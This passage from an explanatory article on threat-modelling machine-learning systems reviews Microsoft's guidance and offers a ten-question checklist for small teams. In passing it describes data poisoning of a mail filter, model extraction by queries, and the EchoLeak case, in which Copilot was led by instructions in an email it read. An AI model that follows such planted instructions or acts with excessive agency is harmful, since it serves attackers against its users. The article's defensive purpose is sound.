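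For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people to look for the causes. Kakkad and colleagues' summary of the work lists practitioners' lack of exposure to the attacks, and to tools for dealing with them, as a main obstacle. A discussion of the work on the podcast Human-Centered Security adds that developers need to understand how the threats affect their own systems, know how to build the defenses, and have a reason to build them. The 2019 guidance helps most with the first of these. Its references to academic papers are a poor substitute for instructions, and it can't make time for security work at a company that rewards data scientists only for accuracy.

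### From questions to controls

Microsoft recommended using the AI security risk assessment that accompanied its December 2021 advice alongside the 2019 guidance. The assessment can be seen as an attempt to make the guidance's questions easier to enforce. A team can answer a question such as "how do you verify their trustworthiness?" with almost any paragraph, whereas a control is a requirement that a reviewer can mark as met or unmet.

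Dark Reading reported a rule from Microsoft's assessment that models should use data only from trusted sources. A reviewer can check this control in a few minutes by comparing the training job's sources with an approved list. But the oil futures company would have passed despite its hacked source, and the mail filter would always fail because it learns from criminals' messages. The filter's team would need a written exception that lists other safeguards, such as alarms for each sender and delayed labels. Controls therefore work best after someone has used the questions to decide which ones fit the system.

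Microsoft's newer page on AI threat modeling suggests measures of success but sets no targets and reports no results. One measure is that teams discover misuse mainly through their logs rather than through users' complaints, which would be easy to count. If the mail filter had 12 incidents in a year and users reported 9 of them first, the team would know that its alarms needed improvement. Another measure, that teams identify risks early, is of little use until somebody defines "early".

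### Ten questions for a small team

A team of two or three people needs a shorter list. The questions below combine the parts of the guidance that later evidence supports with points the guidance missed. They are in the future tense, as Shostack recommended.

| Question | Origin | Why it survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who will be able to add, change or delete anything the model learns from or reads? | 2019, widened | About one in six survey respondents with closed training data took at least half of it from public sources. EchoLeak began with an email that Copilot read. |
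| 2. How will we know if a public source changes after we choose it? | 2019, sharpened | Control of 0.01 percent of a large image dataset cost $60 a year. |
| 3. Which alarm will go off if someone poisons a small part of the data? | 2019, sharpened | An alarm on the daily total missed 100 false reports, but an alarm for each sender would catch them. |
| 4. Will we be able to trace bad data, restore a clean model and retrain it? | 2019 | Without records, the mail filter's team would have to discard 2.25 million messages to remove about a thousand. |
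| 5. Which outside models, libraries and tools will we use, and how will we check and replace each one? | 2019 | Almost half of respondents adapted outside models, and three newer methods missed the supply chain. |
| 6. Who will be able to query the model, what will they get back, and how fast can we cut them off? | 2019, combined | A third of respondents let outsiders send queries and see outputs. Exact scores can reveal a simple model in 21 queries. |
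| 7. How many failed attempts could an attacker make before we noticed? | Mostly new | Attackers of deployed systems seldom succeeded the first time. |
| 8. What will other software do with a wrong output? | New | Weaknesses were often in code that combined several models' outputs. |
| 9. Could a stranger's text make the system act, and what will it be able to do without approval? | New | Language models can follow instructions in an email, and all three newer methods missed excessive agency. |
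| 10. Whom will mistakes harm if nobody attacks, and will some groups suffer more? | 2019, widened | The original questions mention bias only in connection with trolls. |

The list's ten questions take 50 minutes at five minutes each. To meet the developers' requests in the 2026 study, the team should turn every unsatisfactory answer into a ticket with an owner and a test. For example, the mail filter's data science lead might own the ticket for question 3 and have two weeks to plant 100 false reports and show that the alarm goes off.

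The list leaves out the questions about trolling and publicity, though a team with a public chatbot should include them. It also omits the question of whether the training algorithm can resist attacks "on a mathematical level", because few small teams could answer it and defenses with proven guarantees cover only narrow changes. The question about membership inference is left out because the attack did little better than guessing on models with two classes. A hospital should restore it, since the presence of a patient's record in the training data could reveal a diagnosis.

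Nobody has tested these ten questions on a real project, so a team should treat them as a starting point and still do the ordinary STRIDE pass. The team should answer them again whenever it adds a data source, changes the base model or gives the system a new tool. For example, if the mail filter's company replaced its classifier with the assistant, the answers to questions 1 and 9 would change completely, even if the team never trained another model.
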